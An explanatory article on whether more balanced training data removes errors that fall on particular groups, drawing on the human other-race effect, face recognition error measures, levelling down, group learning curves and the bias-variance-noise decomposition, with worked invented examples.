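# Does more diverse training data remove errors that fall on particular groups?

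## What a group-specific failure is and what would count as removing it

A group-specific failure is an error that a learner, human or machine, makes more often on members of one group than another. The best-known human case is the other-race effect, in which people recognise faces of their own race more accurately than faces of another race. Learned models show similar patterns in face recognition and many other tasks. The obvious suspected cause is too little exposure to a group, and the obvious remedy is more exposure. For people, exposure means contact, or everyday experience with members of a group. For models, more exposure usually means rebalancing, in which developers change each group's share of the training data by collecting, dropping, resampling or reweighting examples. Where a model learns from human judgements, it can also mean a more varied pool of raters, the people who label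 data or say which of two answers is better.

More diverse training data might remove group-specific failures, only reduce them, or move them to another group or another kind of error. These outcomes are easy to confuse without definitions, because the gap between two groups can fall to zero while nobody in the worse-served group is better off.

### Measuring the other-race effect

Psychologists have mostly measured own-race bias with a learn-then-recognise test. Participants study a set of faces, then see those faces mixed with new ones and report which they have seen before. *Thirty Years of Investigating the Own-Race Bias in Memory for Faces* (Meissner and Brigham, 2001) pooled 39 articles covering nearly 5,000 participants. Participants had more hits (old faces correctly recognised) and fewer false alarms (new faces mistaken for old ones) with faces of their own race.

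Many later studies use the Cambridge Face Memory Test. It has 72 trials, and in each one the participant sees three faces and picks the one they learned earlier, so guessing scores 33%. In the first 18 trials, participants learn six men's faces from three angles and pick them out in the same photographs. The next 30 trials use new angles and lighting, and the last 24 use new images with added visual noise. The photographs show no hair or clothing, so participants have to remember the face itself.

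McKone, Stokes and colleagues (2012), in *A Robust Method of Measuring Other-Race and Other-Ethnicity Effects*, gave two versions of this test, one with European faces and one with Chinese faces, to 20 people of European descent and 24 Asian overseas students, all in Australia. The European participants scored 76% on European faces and 66% on Chinese faces. The Asian participants scored 85% on Chinese faces and 73% on European faces. The European participants' ten-point drop alone might only mean that the Chinese faces were harder, but the Asian participants did better on those faces, which rules that out. This is why psychologists define the other-race effect as an interaction between the race of the observer and the race of the face, rather than as a difference between two sets of faces.

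For a single person, the usual score is accuracy on own-race faces minus accuracy on other-race faces. McKone, Wan and colleagues (2019) used such a score in *A critical period for faces* because the subtraction removes the effect of general abilities, such as a good visual memory, that raise both accuracies. But the score shrinks equally whether a person gets better at other-race faces or worse at own-race faces, so a study that links contact to a smaller effect needs to show both accuracies. In the three-choice format, every wrong pick is both a failure to find the learned face and a false recognition of a stranger, so a Cambridge score cannot separate those two errors, while the older test can because it measures hits and false alarms.

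A face recognition algorithm has no race, so the definition of the human effect does not apply to it directly. Cavazos, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy comparison across face recognition algorithms*, point out that studies of algorithms generally measure the difference in accuracy between groups of faces. This is a group gap, meaning a difference in error rate between two groups on the same task. A researcher looking for a true counterpart of the human effect has to compare at least two models trained on different populations and check whether each does relatively better on the group most common in its training data.

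### From a face to a yes or no

A modern face recognition system uses a neural network to turn a photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding or feature vector. The network has no built-in representation of any particular person, and it works on people it has never seen. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) described an early and influential version that used 128 numbers per face. The network was trained on triplets of photographs, two of one person and one of somebody else. Training adjusted it until the two photographs of the same person, as points in a 128-dimensional space, were closer together than photographs of different people by at least a fixed margin.

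After training, the system compares faces by comparing their lists. A passport gate is a typical case, and Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, set out the steps: the system computes an embedding from a live photograph, works out how similar it is to the one from the passport, and accepts the traveller if the similarity score exceeds a preset threshold. (FaceNet used distances, so there a small number meant a likely match. The logic is the same with the sign reversed.)

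Two things can go wrong. A false match occurs when the system declares two different people to be the same person. A false non-match occurs when it fails to see that two images show one person. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), give each error a rate that depends on the threshold $T$:

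$$\text{FMR}(T) = \frac{\text{different-person pairs scoring } T \text{ or more}}{\text{all different-person pairs}}$$

$$\text{FNMR}(T) = \frac{\text{same-person pairs scoring below } T}{\text{all same-person pairs}}$$

False non-matches and false matches have different consequences. If a phone fails to recognise its owner, the owner can try again, but if it accepts a stranger, the stranger gains access. In a surveillance system, a false match can lead to a false accusation.

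Nearly all systems in use apply one threshold to everybody, which can produce different error rates for different groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scores run from 0 to 100 and follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 10. Same-person pairs average 80 in both group A and group B. Different-person pairs average 20 in group A but 30 in group B, perhaps because the network has learned fewer of the features that tell B's members apart. With the threshold at 50, about 13 in 10,000 of A's different-person pairs count as matches, against about 228 in 10,000 of B's, so B's false match rate is about 17 times A's.

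Raising the threshold to 60 lowers the false match rate in both groups, to about 0.3 in 10,000 for A and about 13 in 10,000 for B. But the system now misses about 228 in 10,000 true matches in each group, up from 13. The difference between the groups' false match rates has shrunk from 214 to 13 in 10,000, while the ratio has grown from 17 to more than 40, so whether the gap has narrowed depends on which measure is used. "Group gap" here means the difference, but many audits publish ratios, so a reader has to check which one an audit reports.

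NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes unequal false match rates to displaced scores of this kind, with under-representation in the training data as one possible cause. It ties false non-matches more closely to photograph quality, such as poor lighting of dark skin, so changing the training data may well affect one error but not the other. The invented numbers are not extreme. In *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026), one system's false match rate on real faces was 8.7 times as high in the worst-affected group as in the least-affected one.

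Three ways of measuring accuracy can hide such a gap. The first is to summarise accuracy over all possible thresholds. On this measure, where 1.0 is perfect, the two newest of the four algorithms that Cavazos and colleagues tested scored above 0.999 for both Caucasian and East Asian faces. Yet at any single fixed threshold, all four produced more false matches for East Asian faces. The second is to compare accuracies after choosing the best threshold for each group separately. Linghu and colleagues call the results overly optimistic, and they follow an international standard, ISO/IEC 19795-10, that recommends one threshold for all groups. The third is to pair people at random. Most random pairs differ in sex, age or origin and are easy to tell apart, so the false match rate is lower than it would be for impostors who resemble their victims.

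### What can happen to a gap

With more than two groups, it helps to report worst-group error alongside the gap. This is the error rate of the group on which a model does worst, and it can be much higher than the average error. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned an image network to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Fine-tuning means further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset, in this case 4,795 photographs, of which only 56 showed a waterbird against a land background. The network misclassified 2.7% of test images overall, but 40.0% in its worst group.

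Suppose a developer changes the training data of a face recognition system and tests it again on groups A and B. The table gives invented results, with false matches per 1,000 pairs of images of different people and false non-matches per 1,000 pairs of images of the same person.

| | A: false matches | B: false matches | A: false non-matches | B: false non-matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
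| Gap disappears because B improves | 1 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Gap shrinks | 1 | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| Gap moves to the other group | 10 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Gap moves to the other kind of error | 1 | 1 | 20 | 60 |
| Gap closes by levelling down | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |

Three of these five changes bring the gap in false matches to zero, but only one of them counts as removal. Worst-group error shows levelling down, because the worst false match rate stays at 10. Detecting a shift to the other kind of error requires also checking false non-matches, where B's rate is now three times A's.

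In the bell-curve example, a developer could produce that shift simply by keeping A's threshold at 50 and setting B's at 60. Both groups would then have the same false match rate, 13 in 10,000, but the system would fail to recognise B's members 17 times as often as A's. This would not fix the underlying problem, which is that the network gives different people in group B similarity scores that are too high.

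A gap that shrinks is harder to interpret. B's remaining four false matches per 1,000 might disappear with more data of the same sort, or they might be an error floor, which no amount of such data would remove. One before-and-after comparison cannot distinguish these possibilities, but a series of models trained on steadily more of B's faces can at least suggest an answer. When a gap moves to another group, it may be a group that nobody thought to test, so finding no gap between A and B is weak evidence about a group C.

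Levelling down means closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) illustrates it with an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. Its developers first relabel the least certain "low risk" Black patients as "high risk". This catches more cancers but causes some needless scans, and they stop when the false alarms become unacceptable. They could close the remaining gap by relabelling uncertain white patients from "high risk" to "low risk". The miss rates would then be equal, but more white patients would have cancers that nobody looked for, and no Black patient would be better off.

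Some losses to the better-served group are trades. If A's error rises because the developer has devoted limited data or model capacity to B, and B improves as a result, people can disagree about whether the trade is a good one. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to losses that benefit no one. They also complain that researchers often publish only the difference between groups, which makes such losses impossible to detect. Reporting each group's error rates before and after the change avoids this problem and takes little extra work.

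### Errors of fact and disagreements of value

All of this assumes that there is a right answer. Face matching has one, because two photographs either show the same person or do not, and a mistaken label is wrong about a definite fact. Adding correctly labelled faces from group B therefore adds evidence about facts that everyone would accept.

Models that learn from human feedback are often in a different position. In a common method, developers show raters two answers to the same question and record which one each rater prefers. They use those choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then use its scores to train another model, typically a chatbot, to give high-scoring answers. Some of the disagreement among raters is about facts. A rater who grew up with a dialect may know that a phrase is a friendly greeting where an outsider hears an insult. Adding such raters corrects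 mistakes much as adding photographs might.

Other disagreements would remain even with more raters. Suppose a user asks how to tell an elderly parent about a terminal diagnosis, and one answer advises full frankness while the other advises holding some things back. The raters are all well informed and attentive, but 70% of those in group A prefer the frank answer and 70% of those in group B prefer the gentler one. A reward model that gives each answer a single score has to rank one above the other, unless it scores them equally. Ranking the frank answer first goes against 30% of A's raters and 70% of B's, while ranking the gentler one first goes against 70% of A's and 30% of B's. A system that took account of who was asking could sometimes avoid this choice. With a single ranking for everyone, ten times as many raters would make the percentages more precise, but the developer would still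 have to decide whose preference to follow.

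## The view that unequal experience is the cause

When a task has a right answer, as face matching does, the simplest explanation for a gap in accuracy between groups is that the learner has seen too little of the group it does worse on. Psychologists call the human version of this idea the contact hypothesis. O'Toole, Deffenbacher and colleagues (1991), in *Simulating the "other-race effect" as a problem in perceptual learning*, trace it to Feingold, who wrote in 1914 that people can tell members of a race apart "in proportion to our familiarity" with that race. Feingold expected Asian people to look alike to an American who had met few of them, and the same to be true of white people for an Asian person who had met few of them.

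O'Toole and colleagues judged that there was little support for three rival explanations, which were that the faces of some races are harder to identify, that prejudice makes people less accurate, and that people process other-race faces more superficially. The direct evidence for the contact hypothesis was mixed. Several studies found a smaller other-race effect among people in integrated surroundings, but some found no relation between the contact people reported and how well they recognised faces. O'Toole and colleagues suspected that the measures of contact were too crude, and they put more weight on training studies. Attempts to improve people's recognition of own-race faces had all failed, while similar training with other-race faces had worked. The contact hypothesis can explain this, because a few more hours of practice add almost nothing after a lifetime of practice with one kind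 of face, but they help a good deal where practice has been scarce.

### Faces as points in a space

The contact hypothesis does not explain how seeing many faces of one kind makes them easier to tell apart. *A Unified Account of the Effects of Distinctiveness, Inversion, and Race in Face Recognition* (Valentine, 1991) proposed a mechanism known as face space. Each face a person knows is a point in a space with many dimensions, and the closer two points are, the more alike the faces look. The theory does not specify the dimensions, which could be measurements, such as the distance between the eyes, or overall qualities, such as apparent age. *Face-space* (Valentine, Lewis and Hills, 2014) reports one estimate of 15 to 22 dimensions, from a model of how people recognise caricatures.

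The points are densest around the average face and thin out further away. Seeing a face places a new point in the space, with some error, and the error grows if the glimpse is brief or the face is upside down. The viewer recognises the face if the new point falls close enough to a stored one and far enough from the next nearest. A distinctive face has few neighbours, so a moderate error is unlikely to cause a mistake, but the same error with a typical face can lead the viewer to take it for someone else's. This accounts for a finding unrelated to race. *Face-Space Models of Face Recognition* (Valentine, 1999) describes how people recognise distinctive faces more often than typical ones and are less likely to mistake a new face for one they have seen if it is distinctive.

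As people learn to tell apart the faces around them, they give more weight to the dimensions that separate those faces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that faces vary on only two dimensions. Two members of group A typically differ by 10 units on the first and 2 on the second, while two members of group B differ by 2 on the first and 10 on the second. The two groups are equally varied. But a viewer who grew up among A's members gives the first dimension a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.2. For this viewer, two A faces are $\sqrt{10^2 + 0.4^2} \approx 10$ units apart, and two B faces only $\sqrt{2^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.8$. An error of 2 or 3 units would rarely confuse two members of A but would often confuse two members of B. A viewer who grew up among B's members would have the opposite difficulty, and this interaction defines the other-race effect.

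Crowding should produce false alarms in particular, and viewers do make more of them with other-race faces. According to *Those Virtual People all Look the Same to me*, an other-race face activates many stored neighbours at once, so the viewer cannot easily judge whether they have seen this face before or only similar ones. Brain activity also shows signs of crowding. *Revealing the neural representations underlying other-race face perception* (2025) used participants' neural responses to measure how well a decoder could distinguish pairs of faces, and converted the results into distances. Own-race faces were further apart than other-race faces, by an average of 2.78% for East Asian participants and 1.44% for White participants. Both differences are in the expected direction, though small.

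Valentine and colleagues add two qualifications from a 1995 study by Chiroro and Valentine. Participants recognised other-race faces well only if their social surroundings had required them to learn a number of them as individuals, and merely seeing such faces was not enough. These participants were also slightly worse at recognising own-race faces than people who had never met the other group. The two-dimensional example shows how this loss could arise. If attending more to one dimension means attending less to the other, a viewer who needs to recognise both groups might weight each dimension at 0.7. Typical pairs in either group would then be about 7 units apart, a large gain for B and a modest loss for A.

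### The early simulations

It is hard to test this theory on people, because those who have seen different faces usually differ in culture and upbringing as well. A simulated learner has only the history that researchers give it. O'Toole and colleagues digitised 319 photographs of young Caucasian and Japanese adults, each as a list of 33,975 numbers, and used them with an autoassociative network, which learns to reproduce its own input. If $f$ is the list for one face, the network's reconstruction is $\hat{f} = Af$, where $A$ is a matrix of connection weights. Training adjusts $A$ step by step to shrink the difference between $\hat{f}$ and $f$. The reconstruction can also be written as a sum:

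$$\hat{f} = (f \cdot e_1)\,e_1 + (f \cdot e_2)\,e_2 + \dots$$

Here $e_1$, $e_2$ and so on are the eigenvectors of $A$, which look like blurred faces and serve as the network's features. The product $f \cdot e_1$ measures how much of the first feature a face contains. The reconstruction lacks any part of the face that the features don't capture.

One network learned 95 Caucasian and five Japanese faces, and another learned a set with those numbers reversed. Both reproduced the learned faces almost perfectly, but each did better on new faces of its majority race than on new faces of its minority race. Its reconstructions of new minority faces also resembled one another more than its reconstructions of new majority faces did, which is the crowding described by face space. The advantage switched races when the majority did, so the photographs of one race cannot simply have been harder to reconstruct.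 A 75% to 25% split gave a similar but weaker pattern.

The recognition results were weaker. When O'Toole and colleagues tested whether the network could separate learned faces from new ones, the majority race had no advantage, probably in part because the test included only five learned minority faces. They then added a second matrix, trained on 40 faces of each race, to represent the study phase of a memory experiment. With the long-term matrix weighted at 0.75 and the new one at 0.25, the network recognised Caucasian faces better than Japanese ones. But the weights were arbitrary, and there were too few Japanese faces to run the reverse case. Valentine also doubts that pixel values are a plausible model of how people represent faces, so the simulation shows that unequal exposure can produce crowding but leaves open whether it does so in the brain.

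Furl, Phillips and O'Toole (2002), in *Face Recognition Algorithms and the Other-Race Effect*, compared four classes of face recognition algorithm to examine how unequal experience could produce the effect. Some algorithms used experience only to find features that encoded the learned faces efficiently. These recognised minority-race faces more accurately than majority-race ones, perhaps because a few unusual faces stand out among many similar ones. The human pattern, in which people recognise faces of the more familiar race better, appeared only when experience also warped the space in which the algorithm represented faces, enlarging the differences useful for telling majority-race faces apart. Modern face recognition networks such as FaceNet learn in roughly this way, because their training moves the representations of different people's faces apart. So if Furl and colleagues are right,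 an unbalanced training set should give such networks an other-race effect.

More recent work with people supports the idea that viewers miss information in other-race faces. Psychonomic Society's *The case of the missing information* describes a 2025 study in which Shoura, Walther and Nestor asked people to judge how similar faces were, then used an image generator to rebuild the faces with only the information those judgements reflected. The rebuilt faces looked realistic but still produced an other-race effect. The study does not itself show that viewers miss this information because they lack experience. To test that, researchers have to control the experience, as Sanchez, Martin and Soto did by training people on invented races in *Controlled Learning Histories with Artificial Races Induce an Other-Race–Like Recognition Effect*.

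### The group learning curve

The experience view also has a statistical form that needs no theory of perception. Estimates generally improve with more data, but each additional example helps less than the one before. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, turned this into a formula for the error of a group $g$:

$$\text{error}_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

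- $n_g$ is the number of training examples from group $g$, and $n$ is the number from all groups together.
- $\sigma_g$ (sigma) sets the size of the error that only the group's own examples can reduce.
- $\tau_g$ (tau) sets the size of the error that examples from any group can reduce.
- $p$ and $q$ are positive numbers that set how quickly those two errors fall as data accumulate.
- $\delta_g$ (delta) is the error floor.

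A model might need both kinds of data. Suppose exam scores rise with hours of study at the same rate in two schools, but pupils at one school start from a higher level. Data from either school help to estimate the shared rate, but only a school's own data help to estimate its starting level. Some pupils will still score higher or lower than expected from their hours of study, and this unexplained variation is the floor on the model's error.

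For a numerical case, take two groups with the same curve and ignore the help that each gets from the other's data ($\tau_g = 0$). Let the error in per cent be

$$\text{error}_g = 1 + \frac{300}{\sqrt{n_g}}$$

so that the floor is 1%, $\sigma_g^2$ is 300 and $p$ is one half. With 90,000 examples from A and 10,000 from B, A's error is 2% and B's is 4%. The table compares three ways of balancing the data.

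| Training set | A's error | B's error |
|---|---|---|
| 90,000 from A, 10,000 from B | 2.00% | 4.00% |
| 50,000 from each (same total) | 2.34% | 2.34% |
| 90,000 from each (collect more of B) | 2.00% | 2.00% |
| 10,000 from each (drop most of A) | 4.00% | 4.00% |

All three close the gap. Keeping the total fixed raises A's error by about a third of a point and lowers B's by five times as much, because B is on the steep part of the curve. Collecting more of B's data leaves A's error unchanged, while dropping A's data makes A worse without helping B. None brings either group's error below 1%, and even a million examples from each would leave it at 1.3%.

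The best mix depends on the goal. If A makes up 90% of the population, the overall average error is 2.20% with the original data and 2.34% with 50,000 examples from each group. The lowest average, 2.17%, comes from about 81,000 examples from A and 19,000 from B, according to a formula in Rolf and colleagues' paper. They proved that when groups differ only in size, the mix with the lowest average error never gives a small group less than its share of the population. A developer who cares only about average accuracy therefore still has a reason to over-represent minorities, though usually not enough to make the groups equal in the data.

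Reweighting a fixed dataset is a weaker remedy than collecting data, because it makes B's existing examples count for more without adding new ones. In Rolf and colleagues' experiments with images, methods that favoured the scarcer or worse-served group helped most when one group was very scarce, but they helped less than training on a better mix of groups. On book reviews, reweighting increased the error.

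Rolf and colleagues fitted their formula to five datasets, letting the exponents differ by group, and it captured the broad trends. For photographs of animals and vehicles, only a group's own examples mattered much, and the exponents were 0.47 and 0.54, close to the square root in the example above. For skin lesions in older patients, the exponent was 0.20, so halving the group-specific error would take 32 times as much data, compared with four times for a square root. The estimates of the floor are less certain. For book reviews, the fitted floor was 0.41 for history and almost zero for fantasy, but the fantasy estimate had a standard deviation of 0.72. The formula can therefore fit the data well without showing how much of a gap more data would remove.

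Not every group needs its own data. If group membership is irrelevant to the task, $\sigma_g$ is zero and the mix of groups in the data makes no difference. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) disputes the common assumption that under-represented groups always gain from more data, and reports that a model's internal representations can help predict when they will.

### Why early experience might matter more

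In the learning curve, experience is the number of examples, regardless of when they arrive. Another version of the experience view holds that early examples matter more because they shape the features the learner uses from then on. The main evidence comes from studies of infants, in which researchers show a baby one face for a while, then show it beside a new one. If the baby looks longer at the new face, they conclude the baby can tell the two apart.

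*The Other-Race Effect Develops During Infancy* (Kelly and colleagues, 2007) tested whether Caucasian infants could tell faces apart within each of four groups: Caucasian, African, Middle Eastern and Chinese. Three-month-olds could do so in all four groups, six-month-olds only with Caucasian and Chinese faces, and nine-month-olds only with Caucasian faces. Psychologists call this change perceptual narrowing. *Perceptual Narrowing During Infancy* (Maurer and Werker, 2014) reports the matching pattern in Chinese infants, who at nine months can tell Chinese faces apart but not African or Caucasian ones.

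Speech perception develops in a similar way. Hindi has two "d"-like consonants that English does not distinguish. Werker and colleagues found that babies in English-speaking homes could tell them apart at six to eight months, though English-speaking adults had difficulty. This ability declined between six and ten months. Perception also becomes harder to retrain with age. Maurer and Werker describe studies in which two to four minutes of listening changed how babies of six to eight months heard a pair of consonants, while ten-month-olds needed twice as long. By 18 months the method seemed much less effective, and in adults it did not raise performance significantly above chance. Psychologists call this a sensitive period, a stage of learning in which experience has a larger or more lasting effect than it has later.

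"Early" could mean that the learner is young or that the experience comes first, and the difference matters for machines. Age seems to matter for speech. French babies born up to three months premature lost the Hindi distinction about 12 weeks later after birth than full-term babies did, so their extra weeks of listening had not made the change happen sooner. For faces, the order of experience may matter more. Sugita (2008) raised monkeys for six to 24 months without letting them see faces, and afterwards they could tell apart both human faces and monkey faces. After a month of seeing only one species, they could tell apart only faces of that species, so the narrowing happened only once they had seen faces. A neural network does not mature as a brain does, but it is trained on some examples before others, so the monkey result is more relevant.

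Maurer and Werker doubt that infants lose an ability. Two older studies that used black-and-white faces without hair found an other-race effect at three months, which suggests that young babies may partly rely on hair and outline. By nine months, infants may develop a more detailed way of seeing familiar kinds of face that does not extend to unfamiliar ones. The effect is also easy to change at that age. Infants who had failed with Asian faces succeeded after watching videos of Asian women for three weeks, starting at around nine months. *Developmental Origins of the Other-Race Effect* (Anzures and colleagues, 2013) concludes that experience with a new race can prevent, weaken or even reverse the effect. The early-experience view therefore requires only that late learning take more experience or achieve less, not that it be impossible.

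### What the view predicts for a model

If the learning curve fully explains the gap between groups, a group's error depends on how many of its examples the model has learned from, not on their order. Rebalancing should then narrow the gap, and equal numbers should close it if both groups have the same curve and the same minimum error. Adding group B's examples late in training should work as well as adding them early, provided that the developer keeps group A's examples in the training mix.

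The face-space account emphasizes the features a network learns rather than the number of examples it sees. Rebalancing the training data should help if the training task requires the network to tell B's members apart, though it may make the network slightly less accurate on A. A late correction should work only if it changes the features. Fine-tuning the layers that produce the embedding could spread B's members out, but enrolling more of them in a face recognition system's database or setting a new threshold would leave them as crowded as before.

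If early experience has a special role, training on a balanced dataset from the start should narrow the gap between groups more than adding the same photographs at the end. A developer who discovers a gap in a finished model might need far more of B's data to close it than would have prevented it, or might have to retrain the model from scratch. Researchers can test for this effect in people by studying adoptees, whose surroundings changed at a known age, and in networks by changing the mix of data partway through training. If late data worked as well as early data, that would be evidence against a sensitive period but not against the learning curve.

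## The view that the task, the labels and the objective are the cause

The group learning curve includes an error floor, which can differ between groups. On a rival view, the amount of data is therefore only one of several causes of a gap, and balancing the data leaves the others in place. The others include the task, the measurements and labels the learner is trained on, and the objective, which is the quantity that training minimises.

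### Category and motive in people

Hugenberg, Young and colleagues developed the best-known human version of this view. *The Categorization-Individuation Model* (2010) attributes the other-race effect to a combination of social categorisation, motivation to tell individuals apart, and perceptual experience. *On the Other Side of the Fence* sets out the steps. Seeing a face automatically brings a category to mind, more strongly if the face is of another race. The viewer then attends to the features that define the category, so its members look alike and are easy to confuse. People also use the category to judge whether identity matters, and usually assume that it does for their own group but not for others. The situation can redirect attention to what makes a person distinctive, but this helps most if the viewer already has practice telling such faces apart.

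The main argument that motive plays a role is that a similar bias appears between groups whose faces do not differ. Wilson, See and colleagues (2014), in *Differences in Anticipated Interaction Drive Own Group Biases in Face Memory*, gave 54 white students a bogus personality test, told each of them they were a "red" or a "green" type, and showed them white faces on red or green backgrounds. Students who expected to deal mostly with their own type recognised its faces better, but those who expected to meet both types equally often did not. Unequal experience cannot explain this difference, because the students had no more past practice with one type's faces than with the other's. The study was small, though, and it shows that motive can produce a bias but does not measure how much of the other-race effect comes from motive.

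How much motive contributes to the other-race effect may depend on where the study takes place. Wan, Crookes and colleagues (2015), in *A cultural setting where the other-race effect on face recognition*, point out that the evidence for motive typically comes from white Americans looking at Black faces, where a higher-status group views a lower-status group with which it has at least moderate experience. They tested 480 Asian and Caucasian participants whose groups had more equal status. Instructions to individuate faces did not reduce the effect, and participants put more effort into other-race faces than own-race ones. Wan and colleagues propose that lack of motive and lack of experience both cause the effect, in proportions that vary between societies. In *A critical period for faces*, McKone and colleagues suggest that the two contributions add up, so where status differs, experience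 alone would shrink the effect without removing it. Direct tests of status have given less clear results. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of social motivation on the other-race effect*, found that students in China remembered other-race faces better with labels such as "doctor" than with labels such as "cleaner", but the students had no significant own-race advantage with either kind of label.

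The features a neural network learns depend on its training task. A network trained only to sort faces by race needs the features that members of a race share. Even if it were trained on a million faces of each race, it could be poor at telling apart two people of the same race.

### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, give the view a mathematical form. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a new sample of the same size from the same population. The typical prediction for a person is the one that most of these models make. A group's error then has three parts:

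$$\text{error}_g = \text{noise}_g + \text{bias}_g + \text{variance}_g$$

- Noise is the error that would remain with the best possible prediction from the information recorded about each person.
- Bias is the error that arises because the typical prediction differs from the best possible one. (The word has its statistical meaning here, not that of prejudice.)
- Variance is the error that arises because individual models depart from the typical prediction, each having learned from a different sample.

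The gap between two groups is the sum of the differences in these three parts. For yes-or-no predictions, the noise and variance terms are multiplied by weights that can be negative.

In an invented example, a hospital wants to predict which patients will survive, and 80% of patients with a certain record do. The best prediction for them is survival, which is wrong 20% of the time. If 90 models out of 100 predict survival and ten predict death, the average error is $0.9 \times 20\% + 0.1 \times 80\% = 26\%$. With more data, those ten models would also predict survival, and the error would fall to 20%.

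Now suppose the models are too simple to describe these patients, so that 90 models predict death and ten predict survival. Their average error is 74%. More data would again make the models agree, but this time on the wrong answer, and the error would rise to 80%.

More examples of the same kind reduce variance, because models trained on different samples then make more similar predictions. Reducing bias requires a more flexible model. A straight line fitted to a curved relationship is accurate only over a short range, and if most of group B falls outside that range, B will have a high error however many of its members are in the data. A larger dataset can help indirectly, by making it safe to use a more flexible model. Reducing noise requires new information about each person, such as a blood test that the hospital had not recorded.

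Chen and colleagues proved that if the noise differs between two groups, no model can give both the same expected error unless it has additional information or departs from the best possible predictions. Without new information, the only way to equalise the errors is to make predictions for the less noisy group worse than they could be, which may amount to levelling down.

Labels can cause random or systematic errors. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) defines noise as the error from disagreement about an example's label, which more careful labelling can reduce. Systematic mistakes are harder to detect. If raters who do not know a dialect mark its friendly greetings as insults, a model trained on their labels will learn to do the same, and adding more greetings labelled by the same raters will reinforce the mistake. A test set with the same mistakes would count the model's wrong answers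 as correct. Chen and colleagues leave historical bias in labels out of their analysis, so a developer could work through all three parts of the error and still miss this problem.

Chen and colleagues' own experiments support both views. They trained a model on census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. It missed 44.8% of the women who did and 38.8% of the men, and it wrongly placed 3.3% of lower-earning women and 11.1% of lower-earning men above $50,000. Increasing the training set from 1,000 people to 10,000 cut the gap in missed high earners by 40%. But according to the learning curves they fitted, unlimited data would still leave a gap of about four percentage points in missed high earners and eight in lower earners wrongly placed above $50,000. The second gap was already about eight points, so more data of the same kind was unlikely to close it.

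They looked for a cause in the group with the widest gap, executives and managers, among whom the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women but only 15.7% of high-earning men. The recorded information may explain managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, classifying managerial jobs more finely could narrow the gap more than adding records would.

In a second experiment, a model used clinical notes to predict which intensive care patients would die in hospital. Hispanic patients had the lowest error although they made up only 3.4% of the data, while white patients made up 70.8%, so a group's share of the data was a poor guide to its error. Black and Hispanic patients had very different error rates, although they died at nearly the same rate, 10.9% and 10.3%. In a third experiment, on book reviews, the model made larger errors when the author was a woman. Chen and colleagues estimated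 that collecting more reviews of the less represented gender might close that gap completely. They regard data collection as a good remedy that developers often neglect, provided that variance is the problem.

### Equal data and equal error

Unequal floors change what balancing can achieve. Take the earlier curve, in which the reducible part of a group's error is $300/\sqrt{n_g}$ per cent, but give A a floor of 1% and B a floor of 2%:

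$$\text{error}_A = 1 + \frac{300}{\sqrt{n_A}} \qquad \text{error}_B = 2 + \frac{300}{\sqrt{n_B}}$$

| Training set | A's error | B's error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 from A, 10,000 from B | 2.00% | 5.00% | 3.00 |
| 50,000 from each | 2.34% | 3.34% | 1.00 |
| 21,000 from A, 79,000 from B | 3.07% | 3.07% | 0.00 |
| 1,000,000 from each | 1.30% | 2.30% | 1.00 |

Splitting 100,000 examples equally between the groups leaves an error gap of one point, the difference between their floors. Equal error requires 21,000 examples from A and 79,000 from B. Compared with an even split, this lowers B's error by about 0.27 points and raises A's by about 0.73. If the groups are equally common in the population, a developer has to choose between the even split, which gives the lowest average error, and the uneven split, which gives the lowest worst-group error.

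A larger budget does not remove this choice. Once the developer has 90,000 examples from A, A's error is 2%, which B could match only with infinite data. From then on, the developer would have to withhold examples of A from the model to keep the two error rates equal. Lowering B's floor would work better. If better cameras or labels lowered it to 1%, an even split of the original 100,000 examples would give both groups an error of 2.34%, and the improvement would not raise A's error.

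Training on balanced datasets of increasing size can help to tell the two views apart, because unequal error floors should make the gap between groups level off above zero. Real curves are harder to read. Chen and colleagues warn that at practical sample sizes, the part of the error that is still falling tends to hide the floor.

### What training minimises

The remaining cause is the objective. Developers usually train a model to minimise its average loss, where loss is a measure of how wrong each prediction is. With two groups and $n$ examples in all, the average is

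$$L = \frac{n_A}{n}\,L_A + \frac{n_B}{n}\,L_B$$

so each group counts in proportion to its size. This favours the majority when the model has limited capacity, meaning that it cannot fit everyone at once. Suppose that A supplies 90% of the examples and that the model can learn only one of two rules. One rule is wrong for 5% of A and 30% of B, while the other is wrong for 10% of each. The first has an average error of 7.5% and the second 10%, so training selects the first.

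Reweighting changes which rule training selects. If the developer multiplies each example's loss by the inverse of its group's share, both groups count equally. The first rule then scores 17.5% and the second still scores 10%, so training selects the second.

This argument assumes that the model must make mistakes somewhere. Large neural networks can often fit every training example, and a weight has little effect on a loss that is already close to zero. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 photographs of each. They weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights changed how many test images the network classified as dogs, but this effect had largely disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. On an average test image, 82% of the differently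 weighted models agreed on the label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point.

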